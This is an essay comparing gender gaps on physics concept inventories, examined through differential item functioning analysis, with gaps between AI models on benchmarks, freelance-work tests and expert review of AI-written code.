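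Those percentages correspond to 15 and 38 projects. The gap of 9.6 points is more than three times its standard error of about 2.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference in spending limits is a more likely one. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and GPT-5.5 up to $50, because Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text. They set both limits high enough that few projects would reach them, which should have kept the advantage small, but a fair comparison might still give a somewhat smaller gap.

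### A gap on short questions

The best candidate for a divergence in the physics direction comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and records what a model does when it does not know the answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of those questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer:

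hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

In October 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the firm reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra and Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, but differences this large are unlikely to come from the settings alone.

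The rate does not depend directly on how many questions a model answers correctly. If two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions, while the one with a rate of 4% gives one or two wrong answers and declines the rest. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would give both models 60%, but someone who relied on the answers without checking them would accept many more wrong ones from the first model.

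Broad indexes barely reflect this gap. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon differed by 46 points in how often they guessed, yet they scored 169 and 166 on the ECI in October. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on its own Intelligence Index despite the rate of 59%. Fable 5.2 led that index with 65, a score it reached across nine sets of tests, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). Averaging over nine tests reduces the effect of any one of them. If AA-Omniscience counted for a ninth of the index and measured only the hallucination rate, a difference of 55 points in that rate would change a model's index score by about 6 points.

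This matches only half of the physics finding. The models differ widely on short questions, but they nearly tie on an index of benchmarks rather than on realistic work. Matching the other half would require giving Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon the same long assignments and finding that they did equally well. Their results might still differ, since a made-up fact can ruin a legal memo, but they might be similar if the assignments let both models look things up.

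In the October round of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65%, although each led on some of the benchmarks. As in physics, the narrow tests showed gaps and the realistic suite showed none. But the gaps were only a few index points, and two models could tie on 11 tasks even if their real difference were 10 points or more.

Whether two models tie on a benchmark index can also depend on which version is used. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) traces a widely repeated lead of 66 to 61 for Fable 5.1 to an outdated version of an independent index. On the current version, which uses different tests, both models scored 53. Improvado, a marketing software company, gives the same figures for Artificial Analysis's index. Similarly, physicists in Colorado found a gap on the BEMA that did not appear on the CSEM.

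### Models against professionals

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI models with professionals, but their results are very different. For GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts then compared a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten the professional on 70.9% of the tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 did so on 2.5% of the tasks.

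Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test suite in *Remote Labor Index* from work that clients had commissioned. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, bought samples of their past projects, and added a few dozen from elsewhere. Each project includes the client's brief, the accompanying files and the work the professional delivered. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. The median price was $200 and the mean was $633.

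A grader reads the brief, examines the AI's work and the professional's, and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least equal. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project but found them inadequate, because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of a professional standard. Epoch's rubric scores may be too high for the same reason.

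Graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. At launch, however, the best AI agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two graders who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95). The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well graders recognised the few successes.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. US export controls interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行*, a Chinese news report from July 2026. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, well ahead of the others.

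The Center for AI Safety found that models' success did not fall as the freelance projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the contrast with GDPval, even though the projects took people more than twice as long as the tasks in earlier suites. Models finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game.

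The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, on which models had already come close to human quality. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, animation and audio work. Its designers left out some work that models might do well, including behind-the-scenes website programming, because graders could not easily judge it in a web browser. They also left out work that requires talking to the client, which probably raises the models' scores. Anyone who wanted a single figure for how close AI is to professional quality would first have to decide which professions to count and how much weight to give each.

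A low score can also conceal differences between models. Before the latest three models arrived, most scores lay between 1.25% and 4.17%, or between 3 and 10 projects out of 240. Two models that each complete 5 projects have tied only in the sense that two students do when both are guessing on the CSEM. Mazeika and colleagues deal with this by also asking graders which of two AI attempts comes closer to finishing the job. They convert the answers into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use:

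odds that A's work beats B's = 10^((A's rating − B's rating) / 400)

A 400-point lead in the ratings means odds of 10 to 1 that graders will prefer the higher-rated model's work, and a 100-point lead means they will prefer it about 64% of the time. The ratings can separate two models even when no client would accept the work of either. A test with a maximum score can fail to separate models that differ in ability. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and two models with scores like those would tie whether or not they were equally capable.

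### The same work under two judges

Two test suites may give different results because of their tasks or because of how the work is marked. Some researchers have separated these causes by having the same work marked twice.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human graders. The judge opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of four older models' work, as human graders had, and then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders passed 6.25% and 8.33%.

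The success rate had risen more than fivefold since the older models according to the AI judge, but had roughly doubled according to the human graders. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a marker can go wrong. The client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and, separately, a crude and malformed 3D model. A marker who didn't open the 3D file would miss the problem.

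This comparison is cleaner in software, because programmers already write automatic tests for their code. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared such tests with human judgement in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of that code could be added to the project without further work. The automatic tests did not check for the most common faults, which were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code.

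Eighteen tasks and one model are limited evidence, and METR followed up with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix real faults in open-source projects, and each project's tests then check the fix. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models and would have rejected about half of the ones that passed the tests.

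METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. Reviewers are evidently inconsistent or have become stricter, and METR's estimate of one half already allows for that. The same caution applies to every comparison between models and professionals. If a second freelancer redid the Remote Labor Index projects, graders would surely reject some of that work too, so the proper human benchmark is probably below 100%.

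These studies mostly concern the level of a model's score, so they do not by themselves show two models diverging, but they do show how that could happen. Two models could tie on the automatic tests even if the people who maintain the code would accept half of one model's passing code and three-quarters of the other's.

### Benchmarks and realistic results rise together

People find divergences between leading models easily, partly because they look for them. Over a longer period and a wider range of models, benchmark scores and realistic results mostly improve together. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the Remote Labor Index (6.3% against 2.5%), and Anthropic's models rose from 4.17% for Opus 4.6 to 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. On Epoch's October tasks, models with published weights did worst, struggling even with well-defined work, and they generally trail on benchmarks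 too. METR's maintainers accepted more code from newer models, although the acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, of a kind that suits current models well, but it measured how much people got done, and Fable 5 also does far better than Opus 4.6 on freelance projects.

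A rank correlation measures only how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the models, so it can be high even when the scores themselves are badly wrong. The Center for AI Safety reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between its AI judge and its human graders, where 1 would mean identical order, yet the judge overstated the newer models' success by a factor of two or three. That figure also compares two ways of marking the same work, and the correlation between a benchmark and realistic work could well be lower.

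Even a high correlation between benchmarks and realistic work would leave room for gaps like the one at Epoch. Suppose that each point on an index is worth 1.5 percentage points of realistic work, and that models with the same index score still scatter around the expected result with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Among models of every quality, with a standard deviation of 10 on the index, the correlation would be

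r = 15 / √(15² + 8²) ≈ 0.88

Among the few best models, with a standard deviation of only 2 on the index, the same relationship would give

r = 3 / √(3² + 8²) ≈ 0.35

The numbers are invented, but the effect is general. An index can separate strong models from weak ones well and still be a poor guide to choosing between the top two. In this example, two models with identical index scores would typically differ by about 11 points on realistic work (8 × √2), and roughly one such pair in eight would differ by 17 or more.

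## The view that faulty or unfair questions create the gap

Men may outscore women on the FCI partly because some of its questions are harder for women than for men who understand forces equally well. A course exam has different questions, so a gap caused by the FCI's questions would shrink or disappear there.

*Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (Traxler, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) makes the fullest case for this explanation. Earlier studies had checked how well the FCI works as a test or compared men's and women's total scores, but few had done both. The checks usually treated all students as one group, and much of the data came from calculus-based courses in which at least three-quarters of the students were men, so a question that worked badly for women could easily pass. In the largest of the paper's three samples, ten questions were too hard for women before teaching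 by a common rule for writing tests, because fewer than 20% of women answered each one correctly. Only six questions looked too hard when the data for men and women were combined.

Traxler and colleagues call a question fair if men and women of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, so a question can be fair even if men do better on it overall. They use "ability" to mean only skill at answering conceptual physics questions like those on the FCI.

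### How to test a question for unfairness

A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people with equal measured ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. The Mantel-Haenszel method, a common way to look for DIF, first sorts students into levels by their total test score. Within each level, the researcher compares each group's odds of a right answer, meaning the number of students in the group who got the question right divided by the number who got it wrong.

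Suppose that at one level 80 men answer a question correctly and 20 do not, while 60 women answer it correctly and 40 do not:

men's odds = 80 / 20 = 4

women's odds = 60 / 40 = 1.5

odds ratio = 4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.67

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that men and women with the same total score did equally well on the question. The researcher then pools all the levels, giving more weight to those with more students. If N is the number of students at a level, the formula is:

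pooled odds ratio = sum of (men right × women wrong / N) ÷ sum of (men wrong × women right / N)

The level above adds 80 × 40 / 200 = 16 to the first sum and 20 × 60 / 200 = 6 to the second. Suppose that at a lower level 30 of 100 men and 8 of 40 women answer correctly. That level has an odds ratio of 1.71 and adds about 6.9 and 4 to the two sums. The pooled odds ratio is then 22.9 / 10, or about 2.29.

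The last step puts the result on a scale that the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, has used for decades:

DIF value = −2.35 × ln(odds ratio)

This gives −2.35 × 0.98, or about −2.3, for the first level alone and about −1.9 for the two levels together. Negative values favour men and positive values favour women. The organisation treats values between −1 and 1 as negligible, values of 1 to 1.5 in either direction as small to moderate, and anything beyond 1.5 as large. The invented question therefore shows a large effect in favour of men.

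### The unfair questions on the FCI

The main sample came from the mechanics course at the University of Arkansas, where 3,628 men and 1,088 women took the FCI after instruction. Men averaged 73% and women 65%. Eight of the 30 questions showed a large effect, six against women and two against men.

| FCI question | Men correct (%) | Women correct (%) | DIF value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: path of a cannonball shot off a cliff | 93 | 80 | −1.97 |
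| 14: path of a bowling ball falling from an airplane | 67 | 40 | −1.97 |
| 21: path of a drifting rocket with its engine on | 47 | 23 | −1.86 |
| 22: speed of the same rocket with its engine on | 58 | 34 | −1.61 |
| 23: path of the rocket after the engine goes off | 77 | 45 | −2.70 |
| 27: a large box that someone stops pushing | 77 | 53 | −1.87 |
| 9: speed of a puck after a kick | 80 | 84 | +1.89 |
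| 15: a small car pushing a large truck | 60 | 66 | +1.77 |

Questions 14, 21, 22, 23 and 27 make up a sixth of the test but produce more than half of the gap, about 4.4 of the 8 points.

Traxler and colleagues removed the unfair questions and recalculated the DIF values. They then removed any question that newly showed an effect and repeated this until none did, which took out two more questions and left 20. On these, men averaged 73.1% and women 68.7%. The gap fell from 8.0 points to 4.3, and the effect size from 0.46 to 0.23. Traxler and colleagues also recommend dropping question 29, which weak students answer correctly almost as often as strong ones. On the resulting 19-question version, the gap is 4.7 points, a reduction of somewhat less than half. When Henderson and colleagues take exam performance into account, the unfair questions explain less of the gap, about 30%.

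### Other samples and other inventories

The gap halved only in the sample that Traxler and colleagues used to pick out the unfair questions. The 20-question version reduced it only from 12.9 points to 11.4 in a second sample, from two Midwestern universities, and from 13.5 to 12.7 in a third, from an eastern university. On the 19-question version, the gap was 12.2 points in the second sample and 13.8 in the third.

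These samples included only 146 and 82 women, too few for a DIF analysis of their own, but their small size does not explain why the gap barely moved. A change in the gap is easier to measure than the gap itself, because the same students take both versions. In Arkansas, scores on the full and 20-question versions correlated at 0.96. If the correlation was similar elsewhere, the standard error of the change would be roughly 0.7 points, and a fall of 3.7 points like the one in Arkansas would have been obvious.

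Traxler and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much the students had learned. By the end of the Arkansas course, women had nearly caught up with men on most questions and remained far behind on only a few. In the other samples, women were still behind on most of the test, so removing ten questions changed little. If that is right, the share of the gap due to unfair questions depends on the course as well as the FCI.

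Earlier studies agree on some of the questions. Dietz and colleagues tested about 520 students, and Osborn Popp, Meltzer and Megowan-Romanowicz tested 4,775 high school students. Both teams found that question 23 favoured men and question 9 favoured women, as in Arkansas. But among the high school students, only question 23 had a large effect. Traxler and colleagues describe the support from earlier work as substantial but inconsistent.

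Other inventories contain fewer unfair questions. On the FMCE, Henderson and colleagues found one question or group of linked questions that was substantially unfair to women in one sample, and two in another. When they removed every question that was unfair to either group, too easy or too hard to be useful, the gender gap fell from 14.5 points to 11.9 in the first sample and from 12.0 to 10.8 in the second. On the CSEM, only one question was substantially unfair, in one of two samples, and it was unfair to men. Removing the faulty questions slightly widened the gaps, from 6.1 to 6.3 points in the Arkansas sample and from 5.5 to 5.9 in the other sample.

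The clearest divergence between an inventory and an exam is in the Arkansas electricity course, and by the DIF method, unfair questions account for none of it. This is strong evidence against unfair questions as a general explanation for the gap.

### Rewriting the contexts

If a question about a rocket or a cannon favours men because of its setting, changing the setting should change the gap. McCullough and Meltzer tested this in 2001 with 222 students in an algebra-based course. Some took the original FCI, and others took a version that kept the physics but moved each problem to a setting the researchers thought would be more familiar to women. Performance differed significantly on questions 14, 22, 23 and 29.

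In a later study of people who were not studying physics, McCullough found that women scored the same on both versions, while men scored lower on the rewritten one. The setting therefore seems to affect the gap, but this experiment provides no evidence that the original FCI underestimates women's knowledge. The results fit better with the idea that familiar settings help men. If that help has nothing to do with physics, an instructor comparing men's and women's understanding would still have reason to prefer the rewritten version.

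### What DIF analysis can miss

The Mantel-Haenszel method matches students by their total score on the test being checked, so it can't detect a bias that all the questions share. Suppose the wording of every FCI question lowered women's chance of answering it correctly by 10 percentage points. A woman who understood as much as a man who scored 20 would score about 17. The method would compare her with men who also scored 17 but understood less, and every question would look fair.

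Matching by total score also makes a question's DIF value depend on the rest of the test. In Arkansas, 62% of men and 62% of women answered question 4 correctly, but its DIF value was +1.28 in favour of women because men scored higher on the test as a whole. The effect became negligible once Traxler and colleagues removed the questions that most favoured men.

One reply is to drop the matching and assume that men and women in the course understood physics equally well. Women's course grades in Arkansas were slightly higher, averaging 3.43 on a four-point scale against 3.24 for men. Under this assumption, most FCI questions were unfair to women when asked after teaching, although the same five questions stood out. But grades depend largely on exams, which may not measure the same understanding as the FCI, so taking equal grades as proof of equal understanding assumes from the start that the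 FCI is at fault.

In *Gender Bias in the FCI*, Zachreson analysed 10,504 test results from BYU-Idaho, a private university, in two ways. One analysis took the total score as a measure of ability, as Osborn Popp and colleagues had done. The other assumed that the groups had equal ability, as Traxler and colleagues had in part of their work. Running both analyses on the same data let Zachreson put all three studies on one scale. Otherwise, a question could look unfair in one study and fair in another merely because the researchers had started from different assumptions.

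DIF analysis also does not show why a question works differently for two groups. Zachreson illustrates this by comparing students before and after teaching instead of men and women. A student who scores 15 out of 30 after the course is more likely to answer the questions on Newton's third law correctly than a student who scored 15 before it, because the course taught that law more successfully than other topics. The method would therefore flag those questions, but they are not unfair to students who have yet to take the course. Similarly, a question may favour men because more of them have learned the physics it tests.

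School tests raise the same difficulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) describes an analysis of 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American pupils. Many of the words associated with DIF came from minor topics that the test was meant to cover, rather than from irrelevant content that its writers should have removed.

Traxler and colleagues looked for a cause in the wrong answers students chose. On question 14, 30% of women and 10% of men chose a path on which a bowling ball falling from an airplane curves backwards. On the first two rocket questions, the most popular wrong answer would be right if the engine gave one brief push, although the question says the engine stays on. The word "thrust" may have suggested a brief push. Realistic video games could have made some of these situations more familiar to men, but that explanation does not fit the puck and truck questions,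 which favoured women.

The researchers found no principle or misconception that linked the unfair questions, so they argue that a general failure of teaching is an unlikely cause. However, the lack of a common cause counts equally against the idea that the settings were unfamiliar to women. If women are more likely than men to believe that the ball curves backwards, question 14 is correctly detecting that misconception. A test developer may still reasonably drop the question, because such a large difference on so few questions makes the total score hard to interpret.

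Finally, much of the gap remains on the shorter FCI. Traxler and colleagues claim only that unfair questions explain about half of the gap in their main sample. Even if the same were true in Minnesota, the FCI gap there would fall from 13.4 points to 6.7, still larger than the 3.9-point gap on the final exam.

### Wrong answer keys in AI benchmarks

Critics of AI benchmark questions usually complain that the stored answer is wrong or the question is ambiguous. Such faults are common. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts, with help from AI models, check *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in many subjects. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the other 689.

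Correcting the exam raised all seven models' scores by similar amounts, between 7.8 and 11.5 points. Their order stayed the same, except that two tied models separated slightly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 40.4% to 48.2% and remained first. A fault that lowers every model's score by about the same amount does not create a gap between models, much as a misprint that confused men and women equally would not create a gender gap.

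On the corrected questions alone, the faults affected which model ranked first. Before correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was third with 14.4%, behind Claude Opus 4.6 with 20.0% and Gemini 3 Pro with 19.0%. After correction, GPT-5.2 was first with 52.5%. On the whole exam, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, the set of grade-school math problems, are invalid. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was corrected and second afterwards. The order would not have changed if every model had lost the same number of points on the invalid questions, so other models must have matched the faulty answers more often than DeepSeek-R1 did, perhaps because they read ambiguous questions as the writers had, or because the questions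 had leaked into their training data.

A few faulty questions can create a gap because good models make few errors on an easy benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) finds that on most of the benchmarks it covers, more than half of the models' apparent failures come from faulty questions or answers. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) points out that when models score near the maximum, one or two bad questions can decide their order.

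Longer tasks have more parts that can go wrong. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them. In one kind of fault, the model must sort records, but the test accepts only one order, which the instructions don't specify. The share of tasks with major faults was lowest in mathematics, at 13%, and was 38% in professional work.

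The auditing agent makes mistakes too. When Wang and colleagues checked 56 of its major findings by hand, 73% were fully correct and another 18% partly correct. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, another benchmark of computer work, and changed the order of some models. The higher averages are unsurprising, since no model could be expected to pass many of the flagged tasks. The changes in order are more relevant to a divergence between models. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that corrections have also changed rankings on a benchmark of database queries.

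### Finding bad questions from the models' answers

Item response theory (IRT) offers a way to find faulty questions without reading them all. It estimates the latent ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied a version with four numbers for each question:

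chance of a right answer = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of being marked correct starts near c for very weak models, which can only guess, and approaches d for very strong ones. On a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the stored answer is wrong, the chance falls towards zero as models get stronger, because they become less likely to choose that answer.

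Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, with d set to 1 and then to 0, and flagged the questions that 0 fitted better. They used the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer key. However, the researchers took the true answers mostly from a consensus of strong models, so an error that strong models share could be mistaken for a fault in the key.

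In one flagged question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Most models trained to judge answers agreed with wrong keys like this one about 38% of the time, but Skywork-Reward V2 did so 78% of the time. Land and Bikel suspect that its training fit it too closely to the benchmarks. A wrong key can therefore give one model a clear advantage.

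### Questions that favour some models

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, come closest to repeating the FCI analysis with models. They compared five model families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, instead of men and women. For each question on five benchmarks, they estimated whether some families did better than their overall ability would predict. They then kept the half of the questions with the least DIF, preserving the mix of topics and difficulty.

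The study avoids a weakness of the FCI result. Zheng and Yang split the models into two groups by who released them, used one group to choose the questions, and scored the other on them. They also compared the outcome with results from equally long random sets of questions, since any shorter test would reverse the ranking of some models with close scores.

The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families switched places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% switched on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11% to 25% for random sets of questions. The 47% was on MMLU-Pro, and it is close to the 50% at which a narrow lead on the full benchmark would give no information about which model would lead on the selected questions.

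No family gained on every benchmark, whereas removing unfair questions from the FCI helped women in the main sample. As with the FCI, the search for a cause was unsuccessful. Zheng and Yang had two language models label the content of 250 high-DIF questions and 250 similar ones, without telling the models which were which, and found no reliable difference. They add that the selected questions are not necessarily a better measure of ability.

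Zheng and Yang allowed for up to 128 dimensions of ability, whereas the FCI studies matched students on a single score. Zheng and Yang are therefore less likely to have mistaken a model's real strengths for unfairness, though they still could have. Models with nearly equal total scores can have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two large models that differ by only seven correct answers out of 5,761 on a set of reasoning tasks, yet one does better on the order of adjectives and the other on logic puzzles.

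The form of the answer can also favour one model over another. The same analysis, which covers 1,348 models, includes a term for whether a model does better when a particular answer is correct. A model that tends to answer "yes" would gain from a benchmark on which "yes" is usually right. Bean and colleagues found that 21% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a specific format, which some models have trouble producing, so a model could solve the problem and still score zero because its answer was in the wrong format.

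Badly written multiple-choice questions can also affect how AI models rank. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an audit of 12 benchmarks in which removing such questions changed the rankings more than removing the same number of questions at random. The badly written questions may also have differed in topic or difficulty, so the audit does not prove that the writing caused the larger change. A fairer test would be to repair each question and run every model again. But when language models were used to repair one of the benchmarks, they introduced new flaws in more than half of the questions they revised.

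Translation can make the differences much larger. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 48% of the questions tested on a multilingual math benchmark showed DIF between English and another language, compared with 32% on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. Two models could therefore tie in English and differ in Swahili, partly because the translated questions are no longer equivalent to the originals.

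### How much of a divergence between models this explains

Faulty and unfair questions can easily create or hide a lead of a point or two on one benchmark. Larger effects are less common. When Zhai and colleagues corrected *Humanity's Last Exam*, the gap between models that changed most was Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2, which fell from 15.5 points to 11.8.

In an index that averages nine tests, a change of 3.7 points on one test moves the result by about 0.4. The errors would add up only if they favoured the same company's models across the tests, and Zheng and Yang found no model family with such an advantage. But their study covered models whose weights are public, so it gives only indirect evidence about Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even so, faulty benchmark questions are unlikely to explain most of the 17-point gap between those two on Epoch's work tasks.

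Faults in the work tasks could explain more of the gap, because there are so few tasks. If the November round again had 11, each would count for about 9 points, and a grading rule that wrongly gave Fable 5.2 full marks and Astra none on two tasks would produce the whole gap. The Remote Labor Index is much less vulnerable to a few bad tasks. Fable 5 completed 23 more of the index's projects than GPT-5.5 did, so faults could explain that whole lead only if they made GPT-5.5 fail 23 more projects than they made Fable 5 fail.

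## The view that the two tests measure different abilities

Even if every question is fair, men could outscore women on a concept inventory and tie with them on a course exam because the tests require different skills. Suppose a ball rolls off a table 1.25 metres high at 2 metres per second. A student who knows the formulas can work out that it falls for about half a second and lands about a metre from the table, but may still believe that the ball curves because a forward force on it wears off. In fact, gravity is the only significant force, and the forward speed barely changes. The student can calculate the landing point with algebra and the right formulas, but needs a correct idea of force to explain the curve. If men were better than women on average at explaining and equal to them at calculating, both Arkansas results would be true and neither test would be flawed.

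A student can have one skill without the other. Some of Mazur's students got full marks for calculating what happens in a circuit and zero for explaining it. Henderson and colleagues also think that students learn the two skills in somewhat different ways, and they cite Kim and Pak's *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems*.

But the skills overlap, and the scores do not show by how much. Luck on the day weakens the correlation between any two tests, and a standard formula corrects for it:

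correlation between abilities = correlation between scores / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

The estimated reliabilities were 0.75 for the CSEM and 0.58 for the quantitative exam questions. If the scores correlated at 0.5, as assumed earlier, the abilities behind them would correlate at about 0.76. If the two tests measured exactly the same ability, their scores would correlate at about 0.66. Score correlations of 0.5 and 0.66 both fall within the range of 0.4 to 0.8 from the Pittsburgh courses, so the correlations alone are compatible with one ability or with two.

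### The leftover factor in the Arkansas scores

Henderson and colleagues tried to isolate what the conceptual questions measure beyond general skill at physics. They used each student's score on the quantitative exam questions to predict their four conceptual scores: the CSEM before teaching, the CSEM after teaching, the laboratory quizzes and the conceptual exam questions.

Suppose students who score 79% on the calculations usually score 65% on the CSEM. A student who scores 79% on the calculations and 75% on the CSEM has then done 10 points better on the CSEM than predicted. If the same student also beats the predictions on the quizzes and the conceptual exam questions, something other than skill at calculation is probably helping with all three. The researchers represented this shared factor by a single latent variable, "Conceptual Physics Performance/Non-Quantitative", which they required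 to be uncorrelated with the quantitative score. It represents what the conceptual scores still have in common after the quantitative score is accounted for.

Men averaged 0.44 standard deviations higher than women on this leftover factor. The top quarter of students included 28% of the men and 15% of the women, and the bottom quarter included 21% of the men and 38% of the women. The model fitted the data well by the usual measures, but this was a weak test of the model because there were only four conceptual scores to explain.

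The figure of 0.44 is mostly the CSEM gap in another form. Men and women tied on the quantitative questions, so removing what those questions predict takes the same amount off both averages and leaves the 6-point gap as it was. It does reduce the spread of the scores, which makes the effect size larger. With a correlation of 0.5, the CSEM alone gives

d = 6 / (16 × √(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.43

Henderson and colleagues also found that men and women in the same quarter of the leftover factor had indistinguishable CSEM scores after teaching. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the factor depends more on that CSEM score than on any other. The model does provide evidence, though, that the four conceptual scores share something besides skill at calculation.

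That common element doesn't have to be an ability. Henderson and colleagues defined the factor by what it leaves out, so it could contain anything that helps with conceptual questions but not with calculations, including physics a student learned before the course. They say it must have several components.

Its meaning also depends on which score the researchers controlled for. They note that controlling for the conceptual scores instead might have changed the results. Women matched men on the calculations despite lower CSEM scores, so they did better than those scores predicted. With the same correlation of 0.5, women would lead by roughly 0.2 standard deviations on a leftover "calculation factor". If men's lead on the conceptual factor counts as evidence of a special ability, then women's lead on the calculation factor should too.

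Henderson and colleagues doubt that a separate conceptual ability explains the gap. The quantitative questions also required verbal, logical and graphical reasoning, and some involved difficult applications of Gauss's law, yet they showed no gap. Psychologists have found that men do better on average at some spatial tasks and women at some verbal ones. The conceptual questions probably differ from the quantitative ones mainly in relying more on verbal ability, so if anything women should do better on them.

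The researchers prefer an explanation based on earlier experience. Even a very able student would do poorly on the CSEM without knowing the physical laws, and more men than women take physics at high school. This would also explain why the leftover factor is much more closely related to CSEM scores after teaching than to scores on the instructor's own conceptual questions. The instructor tested what the course had covered, but the CSEM is a standard test that did not fully match the course, so students who had met the subject elsewhere could answer questions the course had not prepared them for.

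The conceptual exam questions may be less closely related to the factor partly because there were fewer of them. But the laboratory quizzes included about 50 conceptual questions per student, compared with 32 on the CSEM, and students took both under the same conditions. The quizzes were still only weakly related to the factor and showed a smaller gap. A general ability to reason about concepts should have helped about as much on the quizzes as on the CSEM, so this evidence favours earlier knowledge as the explanation.

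### The case for one general ability in AI models

Researchers have also asked whether AI models' scores depend on one ability or several, and the evidence for a single ability is strong. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the figure is 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found about 66% on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023).

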